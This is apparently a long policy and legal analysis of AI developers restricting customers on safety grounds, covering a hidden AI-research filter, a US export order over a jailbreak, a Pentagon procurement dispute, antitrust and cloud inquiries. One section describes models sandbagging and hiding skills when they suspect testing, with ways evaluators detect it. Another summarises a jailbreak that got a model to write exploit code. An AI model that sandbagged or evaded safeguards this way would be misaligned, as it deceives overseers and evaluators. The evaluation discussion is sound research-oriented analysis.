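Anthropic described the risk clearly enough for others to discuss, but the evidence in June was mixed. In the same system card, the company judged that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the model, was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research that it could attribute to AI. A developer may reasonably act before a danger becomes obvious, but uncertainty about the danger makes a severe restriction harder to defend.

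The June change mainly made the limit visible to users. Anthropic warned that they might see more mistaken blocks at first, so the visible limit could affect more people than the hidden one. But a user who sees a mistaken block can complain or switch to another model. Under the original policy, a user might have put the weaker answer into a product without knowing anything was wrong.

A restriction that affects only 0.03% of traffic could still be aimed solely at a developer's closest competitors. To check, an auditor would need to see how many flagged requests actually involved frontier development, and how many came from academic researchers, start-ups or large rivals. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Those figures do not show whether Anthropic had also become better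 at recognising AI research.

It is hard to judge whether Anthropic's filter treats customers equally. The filter responds to what a customer asks, so a careful developer and a careless one get the same answer to the same request, but Anthropic said it was worried about developers without adequate safeguards. If that is the real concern, a competitor that can prove it has good safeguards should qualify for more help. Anthropic already vets customers for cybersecurity and biology work, and could do something similar for AI research. A rule that excluded every competitor, however careful, would look more commercially motivated.

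The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic can argue that its safeguards are better than its rivals', and that stopping its own research would let less careful developers overtake it. This could justify treating its researchers differently, but it also makes Anthropic the judge of its own safety. Anthropic could limit its own use without banning it, for example by requiring outside approval before using its strongest model to develop the next one, and by accepting the same checks it would demand of a competitor.

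The strongest evidence against the original policy is that Anthropic replaced it within days, extending to AI research the visible fallback to Opus 4.8 that was already part of the product. Anthropic could still argue that hidden limits were harder to evade, but it evidently came to think this milder measure was good enough. It is less clear whether vetted access would now be milder still and work as well, because Anthropic would have to share more of the model with competitors.

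A developer could meet all six signs without having pure motives, for instance by designing a restriction to satisfy the list. But a visible and narrow restriction with a fair way to qualify for access does less damage, even if the developer also hopes to hurt a rival. A developer acting in good faith may also fail a sign, because an emergency may force it to impose a broad limit first and narrow it later.

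### What outside investigators can see

Public documents were enough to show that Anthropic had hidden its limits and was not applying them to itself, but not whether its filters flagged the right requests or whether a milder measure would have worked.

Anthropic has given METR more access than it gives the public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, so METR could see what Anthropic was leaving out. METR again had deep access in the November 2026 investigation, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Readers could see METR's conclusions but not check all of its reasons.

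An investigator with that kind of access could settle several open questions about Fable. It could take a sample of flagged requests, remove the customers' names and ask independent engineers which ones involved frontier development. If the engineers agreed with the filter 90% of the time for academic researchers but only 50% for competitors, Anthropic would need to explain the difference. The investigator could also read the discussions that led to the limits, much as the jury in the Kodak case heard testimony from Kodak's own manager. It would still depend on Anthropic for access unless a law or contract guaranteed that access.

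### Weaker by training, or only pretending?

A developer can also limit a model through training, so that the model never becomes good at a certain kind of work. The developer then needs no filter to recognise suspicious requests, and everyone who uses the model faces the same limit. But customers get no notice when they reach the limit, and they cannot easily tell a deliberate weakness from an ordinary one.

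A limit trained into a model should show the same six signs as a filter. The developer would need to disclose the limit, explain the risk, and say whether its own researchers were using a stronger version of the model.

METR's November investigation found that Anthropic's acceleration came from models it had not released, three of which had finished training between July and October. A developer can have innocent reasons for keeping a model internal for a while, since it needs time to test the model before selling it. But limiting the research skills of a public model would restrain Anthropic very little if its own staff had better models.

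Evaluators also need to know whether a model lacks a skill or is deliberately underperforming, which they call "sandbagging". One way to check is to train the model a little further on good examples. If its score rises much more than so little training could explain, it probably had the skill already. Evaluators can also look in the model's written reasoning or internal activity for signs of a better answer than the one it gives.

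Help Net Security reports that METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. Checking an early version for sandbagging would be useful, but finding out whether Anthropic had weakened the final version would require running the same tests on both. Even then, the results would not show Anthropic's motive, since a developer can remove a skill for safety, for profit or for both.

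Such checks are getting harder. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said this made their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. A model that recognises a test might hide a skill during it, which is called sandbagging, and use that skill elsewhere. Evaluators who find no sandbagging can be more confident in that result if they have also studied the model's internal activity and records of its real use.

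### Does disclosure help people get around the limits?

Suppliers have a serious argument for some secrecy. A user who learns that a request was blocked can change it and try again, but one who receives a weaker answer may not realise there is a safeguard to get around. Requiring a supplier to explain exactly how it detects dangerous requests would also make the detection less useful.

Hidden limits also harm people flagged by mistake. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 requests, of which 300 are harmless. The people who made those 300 requests will know to look for help elsewhere if the limit is visible, but if it is hidden, they may trust a bad answer. The supplier will also receive few complaints that could help it correct the filter. To be justified, secrecy would have to prevent enough additional misuse to outweigh that harm.

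Secrecy had limited benefit in Fable's case because Anthropic had already announced the policy in the system card. A determined competitor would probably have read the relevant passage, but an ordinary user was much less likely to reach it in a 319-page document.

A supplier can tell people that a limit exists, and when it has affected them, without revealing how it recognises their requests. It can explain its detection method to an auditor in confidence. Banks work under a similar arrangement. Many countries prohibit them from telling a customer that they have reported a suspicious payment, but the report goes to a public authority, which can investigate both the customer and the bank.

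## Whether government approval makes the use of leverage legitimate

A bank that reports a suspicious payment acts under a law, and a public authority can check its work. An AI supplier could claim similar legitimacy if a government ordered or permitted it to cut off a customer. An order leaves the supplier no choice, so the government has to justify the decision. A supplier that only has permission still chooses whether to act, and may do so to hurt a rival.

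### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded losing access at 9:59 p.m.

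The evidence came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic about it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

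That account relies on unnamed sources, and Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government. But Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) reported that a source also told Reuters that Jassy had raised concerns. Anthropic later confirmed that the order followed Amazon's findings.

Amazon was one of several influences. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies had called officials. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Nobody has shown that Jassy asked for a shutdown, and a shutdown could only hurt Amazon's investment in Anthropic. The unnamed callers may matter more, because a competitor without shares in Anthropic would have had much more to gain.

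### Two accounts of the danger

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and that of David Sacks, an administration adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government acted reluctantly and as a last resort. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat.

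Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the evidence as verbal and the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that recalling models over such a narrow jailbreak would stop every developer from releasing anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process.

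*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 30 June 2026) disclosed that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, foreigners barred by the order from using Fable could still get the demonstrated ability from other models.

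Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, but her opinion still carries some weight because she was judging the document itself. The government had not publicly explained its concern by 24 June, so outsiders could not compare its evidence with Anthropic's.

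### Can using a model count as an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a particular company, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about goods or technology that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

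The second ground fits the order badly, because the order also covered Canadians and Britons with no connection to military intelligence. Both grounds depend on treating access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. The House's January vote to cover remote access suggests many members thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

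Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a Fable user, who sends a request and gets an answer without seeing the model's parameters, to a customer of a cloud service. The government could reply that foreign users might copy the model's abilities through distillation. But the export rules exclude compiled software from the relevant restriction on releases to foreigners, even though a determined engineer can sometimes recover its source code.

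Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible, since some of the model's answers could themselves be technology that helps someone build a controlled cyber tool. That argument would support a limit on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign users, including those who want help with a spreadsheet. He also criticised the letter for giving no standard by which other developers could judge when their models might need a licence.

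### Appealing to the department that gave the order

The export regulations let a company appeal to the department's Under Secretary for Industry and Security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* gives the company 45 days to appeal, requires the Under Secretary to decide within a "reasonable time", and makes the decision final within the department. The order stays in force unless the Under Secretary suspends it. The rules neither mention nor exclude "is informed" letters. Anthropic would have been asking the Under Secretary to overrule Lutnick, who heads the department.

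A court provides a more independent check, but a weaker one than in most disputes with an American agency. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute on judicial review, so a challenger is mostly limited to arguing that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The government may also show the judge classified evidence that the challenger cannot see.

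Legion LegalTech, a Californian deployer that makes software for lawyers and has some Canadian programmers working in Canada, sued the US on 23 June. The company called the harm "existential" and argued that it could never regain the ground it was losing, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Although the order was meant to improve safety, it also interrupted safety research by cutting off the UK AI Security Institute while it was testing the models.

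### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and a substantial amount of compute for testing and research.

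The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The government had bargaining power of its own because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was losing customers every day it went without its best model. Early testing and warnings about jailbreaks clearly serve safety. But Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also said the government had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a phrase that could cover almost any demand.

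### The Pentagon objects to safety conditions

The Pentagon had already disputed Anthropic's safeguards, which it considered too strict. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in February 2026 it labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label no American business had received before.

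Any customer may reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere. The label went further, because it also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic could therefore lose business with companies that might have accepted its conditions.

The government relied on two statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the label under a law concerned mainly with sabotage by adversaries. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion 2–1 under the second law. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article, explains that the second law covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system's operation.

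Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government was punishing it for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly.

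At the end of September, the California ruling still appeared to stand, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal in the Washington case. The appeals court ruling applies to Pentagon work and does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government.

The appeals court decided whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, but not whether Anthropic's conditions were wise. The government also had a stake in the dispute because it wanted a more useful product, so its objection is poor evidence that Anthropic abused its bargaining power. For the same reason, government approval would not have been good evidence that the conditions were safe.

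### Why an agreement between developers is riskier

Developers could also agree with each other to refuse a dangerous customer or to slow down their work. American law treats such an agreement much more strictly than one company's decision. Colgate could choose its own customers because it acted alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even if none of the companies is dominant.

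The stricter treatment makes economic sense. In the worked example, a deployer that had not yet built anything could turn down one developer and still make 35 with another. If every developer agreed to refuse it, and it had no usable open-weight model, its outside option would fall from 35 to zero and the equal-split price would rise from 57.5 to 75, although no single developer had become stronger.

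A safety motive does not remove the problem. In the Professional Engineers case of 1978, an engineering society had told its members not to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that competitive bidding made buildings less safe. Without examining whether that was true, the Supreme Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful and must ask Congress if they want an exception.

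The ruling leaves room for joint work on safety that does not suppress competition. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rates how serious a jailbreak is by what it lets an attacker do and how easily others could use it. If each developer decides for itself how to respond to a rating, the scale is mainly shared information. A joint promise to delay their next models would be far harder to defend, because they compete by releasing better models.

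### The requests for an exemption

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on how fast they work. Miller (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. By early October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. The administration called the request "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In business, a moat is a barrier that protects a company from competitors.

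Competition officials had been more guarded in September. Perlman (2026) reported that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. Europe's top competition enforcer raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies.

Developers have a serious argument for acting together, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers while a less careful rival builds the same system anyway. But companies could also profit from a slowdown that did little for safety. Suppose two developers each save 20 by delaying their next models, and customers lose 60 from the delay. Society gains 80 if the delay also prevents 100 of harm to the public, but loses 10 if it prevents only 10. The developers save 40 between them in both cases, so a regulator cannot infer from their support for a slowdown how dangerous the next models are.

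The "moat-digging" charge is strongest if the agreement also binds smaller developers, because it would then preserve the leaders' advantage. If it exempts smaller developers entirely, they can catch up, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The agreement could instead exempt them only until they reach the leaders' current level, and then hold everyone to the same limit. The leaders would give up some of their advantage, and their willingness to do so would test how much they cared about safety.

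An official's informal approval would not exempt companies from antitrust law. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co. (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that the government had known about their scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain it. AI developers that slowed down together after a supportive conversation at the White House would run a similar risk of antitrust liability.

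### What approval can add

| | Commerce order | Pentagon exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rule known in advance | No published test for which models need a licence | Statutes define the risk, but judges disagreed about what one of them covers |
| Evidence | Verbal at first, according to Anthropic | A record that the appeals court examined |
| Treatment of others | Named only Anthropic; an official said no other model had reached Mythos's level | First American company to receive the label |
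| Outside review | A customer sued, and the controls ended a week later | Two courts ruled, under different statutes |

The Commerce order was official but lacked most of what makes official authority trustworthy. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about Fable's launch several times and heard no objection. CEPA noted that Britain and the United States had both reviewed the model beforehand, and that it was offline within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. Earlier official acceptance therefore did not protect Anthropic's customers from losing access.

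A proposal published in War on the Rocks would create a body to evaluate models and a narrow emergency power to act on its findings. Officials would have to give written reasons, respect strict time limits, choose a proportionate remedy and face judicial review, with the burden of proof on the government. Under such a law, Commerce could still have suspended Fable on a Friday evening, but it would soon have had to show that Fable gave attackers something other models did not. If Anthropic's test results were right, the suspension might have lasted a few days instead of 18.

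### What approval cannot cure

Even under a better procedure, companies that bring evidence to the government would still have their own interests. A rival can report a real danger because it wants to take the other company's customers. Officials should still act on good evidence, but they could require the informant to disclose its investments and competing products, and have someone independent repeat its tests. That would protect against exaggeration without discouraging companies from reporting what they find.

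Approval can also make a developer dependent on officials instead of a supplier. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios after the June order. Under Pettit's definition, a developer that has to keep officials happy to stay in business is dominated even if those officials never interfere again. Published standards and an independent court would reduce that dependence, but an official who can act before a court rules still has considerable power.

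Government approval of a safety measure does not justify every advantage a supplier gains from it. If developers got permission to delay new models, customers would have fewer reasons to switch, and each developer might be able to charge more for its existing models. An exemption could forbid developers to discuss prices or divide up customers, and could expire unless the government renewed it on fresh evidence. Even with these limits, developers might profit from the delay without any secret agreement.

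Government approval also would not have protected Legion, which lost access although nobody had accused it of anything. If the government cuts off a model to protect the public, it could compensate blameless deployers from public funds. An American exemption would not bind European authorities, who could still investigate a slowdown that affected customers in Europe.

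## Applying the distinction to developers, cloud providers and deployers

European authorities investigating a slowdown would first have to decide how much power the developers had. Competition lawyers usually begin with market share, but they have no reliable way to measure it for AI models.

### Four measures, four different markets

In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), the law scholar Stefan Thomas considers revenue, tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), downloads and web traffic as measures of market share. Thomas argues that people use models in so many ways that it is hard to find data that cover the whole market and allow fair comparisons.

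The measures can give different results even on a single platform. Vercel runs a gateway that gives software developers access to many companies' models. In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on it but received only 14% of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. The average open-weight token therefore cost about an eighth as much as a closed one. Anthropic received 64% of the spending, so an authority that looked only at spending might think it dominated the gateway, even though open-weight models processed most of the tokens.

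OpenRouter, another gateway, ranks models weekly by token use. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that in one week of October, Chinese models took the first five places and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came eighth, with about 3% of tokens (*Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). Both gateways make it easy to change models, so their customers are probably less locked in than most.

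*The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) cites Hugging Face download figures for models with at least a billion parameters. Meta's models had 23.2% of downloads and Alibaba's had 20%. Another 15.6% were of versions that individuals had made by compressing other people's models to run on smaller machines. It is unclear whether those downloads should count towards the original developers' shares.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
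|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Money that customers pay | Models that people run on their own machines |
| Tokens | Text that models process | The difference in value between a cheap task and an expensive one |
| Downloads | Copies of open-weight models | All closed models, and whether anyone uses the copy |
| Web traffic | Visits to chatbot sites | Products that connect to a model directly |

Better reporting by the large cloud providers would make open-model use easier to measure. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls the existing measures "incredibly imprecise" and has not seen those providers report open-model use separately from their other AI business.

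An authority normally decides which products compete, calculates each firm's share and asks whether the largest firm has market power. Thomas thinks that when the authority cannot measure shares properly, these steps merge into a single study of how competition works. He wants more research for that study, especially surveys.

Suppose a developer charges each of its 100 customers 100 for a service that costs 50 per customer to provide, and an investigator asks them what they would do if the price rose by 10%. If 30 would leave, the developer's profit would fall from 5,000 to 4,200, so competition restrains it. If only 10 would leave, its profit would rise to 5,400. The investigator can also ask where the departing customers would go, to learn which models compete. This method doesn't require calculating market shares, although customers don't always do what they say they would.

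Even a good survey describes customers as a group. The 70 who would stay might include some who love the product and others who cannot leave, and a developer that can tell them apart can raise the price for just the second group. A rule to protect dependent customers therefore needs a measure of each customer's ability to leave.

### How long a customer would go without

A buyer's bargaining position depends mostly on four facts: how much of its supply comes from one source, how long a replacement would take, what switching would cost, and whether an exclusive contract stops it from preparing to switch. For example, a developer might rent part of its compute from one data centre, while a deployer might get its only model from one supplier.

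| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supply from one source | 40% | 100% |
| Time needed to replace it | 52 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Notice in the contract | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Time exposed after proper notice | 39 weeks | None |
| Time exposed after a sudden cut-off | 52 weeks | 8 weeks |

The deployer relies on one supplier for everything but could switch with five weeks to spare. The developer would be short of compute for 39 weeks, even with its other suppliers. A rule based only on share of supply would therefore protect the deployer, although the developer needs protection more.

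The 39 weeks may overstate the developer's loss, because new capacity could arrive in stages. If it arrived evenly over the year, a quarter of it would be in place by the end of the notice period. Over the next 39 weeks, the developer would lose about six weeks' worth of its normal compute use, compared with nearly 16 weeks' worth if all the new capacity came at the end.

An exclusivity clause can make notice useless. If the deployer may not test another model until its contract ends, it can't begin the eight weeks of work needed to switch until the day it loses access. Notice also may not help a deployer that can't afford to switch. The deployer in the earlier worked example could pay the switching cost of 20 from the 32.5 it kept in each contract term, but one that kept only 5 might have to close.

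Spending commitments are harder to classify. In 2023 Ofcom, the communications regulator, warned in its *Cloud services market study final report* that discounts for committed spending could encourage customers to use one cloud for nearly everything. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same agreements and found that they did not harm competition in their current form, because rivals could profitably match them. A commitment should therefore count as exclusivity only if it leaves too little business for another supplier to compete for.

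Estimates of replacement time are still rough. Researchers Nagle and Yue found that open models usually matched a new closed model's performance within 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier, according to MIT Sloan. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, estimates that they trail closed models by about 4.4 months, or 19 weeks, in the length of task they can complete. A deployer that lost a brand-new model after 13 weeks' notice might find an equally good open one at once or have to wait another six weeks. Neither estimate includes the time it would then need to adapt its product.

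### The European and British cloud investigations

Authorities are looking beyond market share in cloud computing. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's cloud, Azure, should be "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, meaning that they control an important route between businesses and their customers. Neither cloud meets the Act's numerical thresholds, but officials can also consider switching costs, lock-in and a company's other businesses.

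The European Commission took the preliminary view that it should designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Amazon replied that more regulation could hurt Europe's competitiveness, and Microsoft complained that the Commission had overlooked Google's growing strength (Maruccia, *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*).

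At the end of November 2026, two unnamed people expected a final decision within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. They said the decision would add new conditions for cloud services but declined to describe them. It was still pending in early December, when TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* put AWS's share of the European market at 30% and Azure's at 25%.

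In Britain, the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that AWS and Microsoft each had significant market power, with 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. The CMA found barriers to leaving, including fees for moving data out and technical differences between clouds, although customers may also have stayed because they were satisfied.

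The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose to work with them informally instead. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, the law firm Macfarlanes called this a surprise and expected people to ask whether the CMA was making enough use of its new powers.

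According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the companies agreed to drop data-transfer fees for customers who switch, for at least 180 days. That is about twice as long as 13 weeks' notice, which suggests how slow a large move can be. The companies also agreed to connect their data centres more directly with each other's and with Google's.

The CMA found that Microsoft charged AWS and Google much more for some of its programs than it charged customers on its own cloud. The CMA later opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software, partly because it had seen no material progress on licensing. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software.

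| Inquiry | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gatekeeper investigations | AWS and Azure | Preliminary findings against both | Final decision expected within weeks, then six months to comply |
| EU review of the Digital Markets Act | Whether its duties suit cloud services | No result announced when the Commission published its June findings | Possible new duties |
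| UK work on cloud services | AWS and Microsoft | Voluntary changes; formal investigation still possible | Update in spring 2027 |
| UK business software investigation | Microsoft's office, security, database and operating-system software | Microsoft's special status proposed | Decision by 13 February 2027 |

The CMA was still gathering evidence in November. Its *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records a call for information on how cloud developers manage users' identities and use Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Both can make it harder to leave a cloud even when moving the data is free.

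Easier switching would make cloud customers less dependent on their providers but would not address most of the disputes described so far. SpaceX's lease with Anthropic and OpenAI's contract with Cursor fall outside all four inquiries. If a European duty not to favour one's own products covered the models that AWS and Azure sell, it could help Anthropic, which gets nearly half its revenue through cloud providers. Being able to move data to another cloud would not give a customer more time before a cut-off.

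The British cloud findings are also a poor guide to AI compute. In 2025 the CMA found that specialised chips did not yet have much effect on competition in cloud infrastructure, partly because only a few customers, mainly developers, rented them. It also thought AI played a limited part in customers' choice of cloud. A year later the Commission took the preliminary view that AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor". The market may have changed that quickly, or the two authorities may have read different evidence.

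### A test in five steps

None of these inquiries provides a test for cases where a supplier cuts off a dependent customer for a stated safety reason. The test below combines existing rules, but no court or legislature has adopted it as a whole.

1. **Dependence.** Would the customer suffer serious harm before it could replace the supply? Japanese and German law on unequal business relationships already ask similar questions. If the answer is no, ordinary contract law is enough.
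2. **Link between the demand and the risk.** Would the supplier's demand reduce the danger it describes, without going much further than necessary? EU law already asks this when a dominant firm defends a restriction.
3. **Equal treatment.** Do comparable customers, and the supplier's own business, face the same condition? German law already prohibits some unjustified differences between customers.
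4. **Evidence.** Can the supplier support its reason with records from the time of the decision? Both EU law and the American Kodak case already give weight to a firm's evidence for its reasons.
5. **Notice with review.** Does the customer get enough time to replace the supply? If the danger is too urgent for that, can someone outside the supplier quickly review the decision?

Most suppliers would never reach the later steps. A supplier that gives a customer enough notice to find a reasonable replacement can stop serving it for any lawful reason, including dislike of the customer's new owner. It needs a safety reason only if it wants to act faster or impose a condition that the customer cannot escape. Suppliers therefore keep much of the freedom that Colgate had to choose its customers. Where no replacement will ever be available, as the providers of AI assistants on WhatsApp claimed, longer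 notice cannot help and the dispute has to be decided under the law on dominance.

The test does not limit ordinary prices. If a developer says its costs have risen and asks for more money, it is making a commercial demand, which can be judged as such under an economic-dependence law. But a developer that says it is worried about misuse and then asks only for more money fails the second step, unless the money pays for extra monitoring.

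The three decisions in the next table are invented but resemble real disputes. A cloud provider suspects a developer of a dangerous training run and gives it 13 weeks' notice that it is taking back 40% of the developer's compute. A developer stops giving a security company access to its strongest cyber model, without notice, after users of the company's product write malicious software. A deployer sells office software with an assistant built on another company's model. It blocks rival assistants from customers' documents because those assistants might leak data.

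| Step | Cloud provider takes back compute | Developer suspends its cyber model | Deployer blocks rival assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | High: replacement takes 52 weeks | Moderate: replacement takes 8 weeks, and an older model still works | High: rivals have no other way into the documents |
| Link to the risk | Weak: the run could move elsewhere, while harmless work stops | Strong: users were getting the harmful help from this model | Partial: leaks are a real risk, but some rivals may protect data well |
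| Equal treatment | Fails if the provider's own training runs face no similar check | Passes if other products with the same misuse lose access too | Fails if the deployer's own assistant has not passed the same security test |
| Evidence | Usage records show a large run, but not what the model can do | Records show the requests and answers | Security tests could show which assistants leak data |
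| Notice with review | 39 weeks too short, so it needs outside review | Immediate suspension, with review within days | No emergency, so rivals should get time to fix faults |
| Likely result | Investigate the run before taking back the chips | Suspension stands if the records are accurate | Replace the ban with a security standard for everyone |

Shares of the AI model market would not reflect an office-software company's power at all, since it might not have trained a model. An article in the National Law Review argues that control of the route to customers may matter more than having the best technology. Microsoft can put its Copilot assistant inside programs that people already have open at work. The CMA says it plans to examine, among other matters, whether other AI companies can compete with Copilot on equal terms.

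The cyber case is the easiest because the developer can see the harmful requests and stop the specific service that answers them. The cloud provider has much less information, and its remedy is much less precise. It may still be right about the danger, so if it fails the test, the result should be an urgent inquiry rather than an assumption that it is lying.

### When the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer applying the test will make mistakes. Suppose suppliers cite safety as the reason for 100 cut-offs, and 20 of those reasons are pretexts. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 80% of the pretexts but wrongly rejects 10% of the sincere reasons.

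| | Reviewer blocks | Reviewer allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretexts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sincere reasons | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

A third of the cut-offs that the reviewer blocks are sincere. Sincere cut-offs outnumber pretexts four to one, so even a low error rate blocks many of them by mistake. If only 5 of the 100 cut-offs were pretexts, about 70% of the blocked ones would be sincere. Nobody knows the real proportion of pretexts, because suppliers do not publish their refusals and a successful pretext looks like a safety decision.

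A sincere supplier can also be wrong about the danger. Suppose the reviewer restores access to 24 customers, including eight from the sincere cases. Two of those eight really are dangerous, and the other 22 customers are harmless. On the figures used earlier, each harmless customer avoids a loss of 20, or 440 in total. If each dangerous customer does 480 of harm, the total harm is 960, which exceeds the losses avoided. If each does only 100, the total is 200 and the review is worthwhile.

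The reviewer should therefore require stronger proof of a pretext before restoring a capability that could do great harm. It could accept weaker proof when the customer wants only an ordinary writing assistant. With a single standard, the reviewer would either miss too many pretexts in everyday cases or restore too much access in dangerous ones.

A second reviewer could check every cut-off that the first wants to block. If the second reviewer were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, sincere cut-offs blocked would fall from 8 to about 1, but pretexts caught would fall from 16 to about 13. In practice both reviewers would probably see the same records from the same supplier, so they would often make the same mistake.

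### Who should decide?

A competition authority has experience with pretexts and can demand internal documents, but it takes much longer to complete a full investigation than a company takes to cut off access. The timetable in *Cloud services market investigation*, by Britain's CMA, runs for nearly 22 months. Mondaq's *Getting Down To Business?* explains that the CMA has nine months to decide whether a company should have strategic market status, and that it can impose special rules only after that decision. The CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) sets aside several of those nine months for evidence, consultation and Microsoft's replies.

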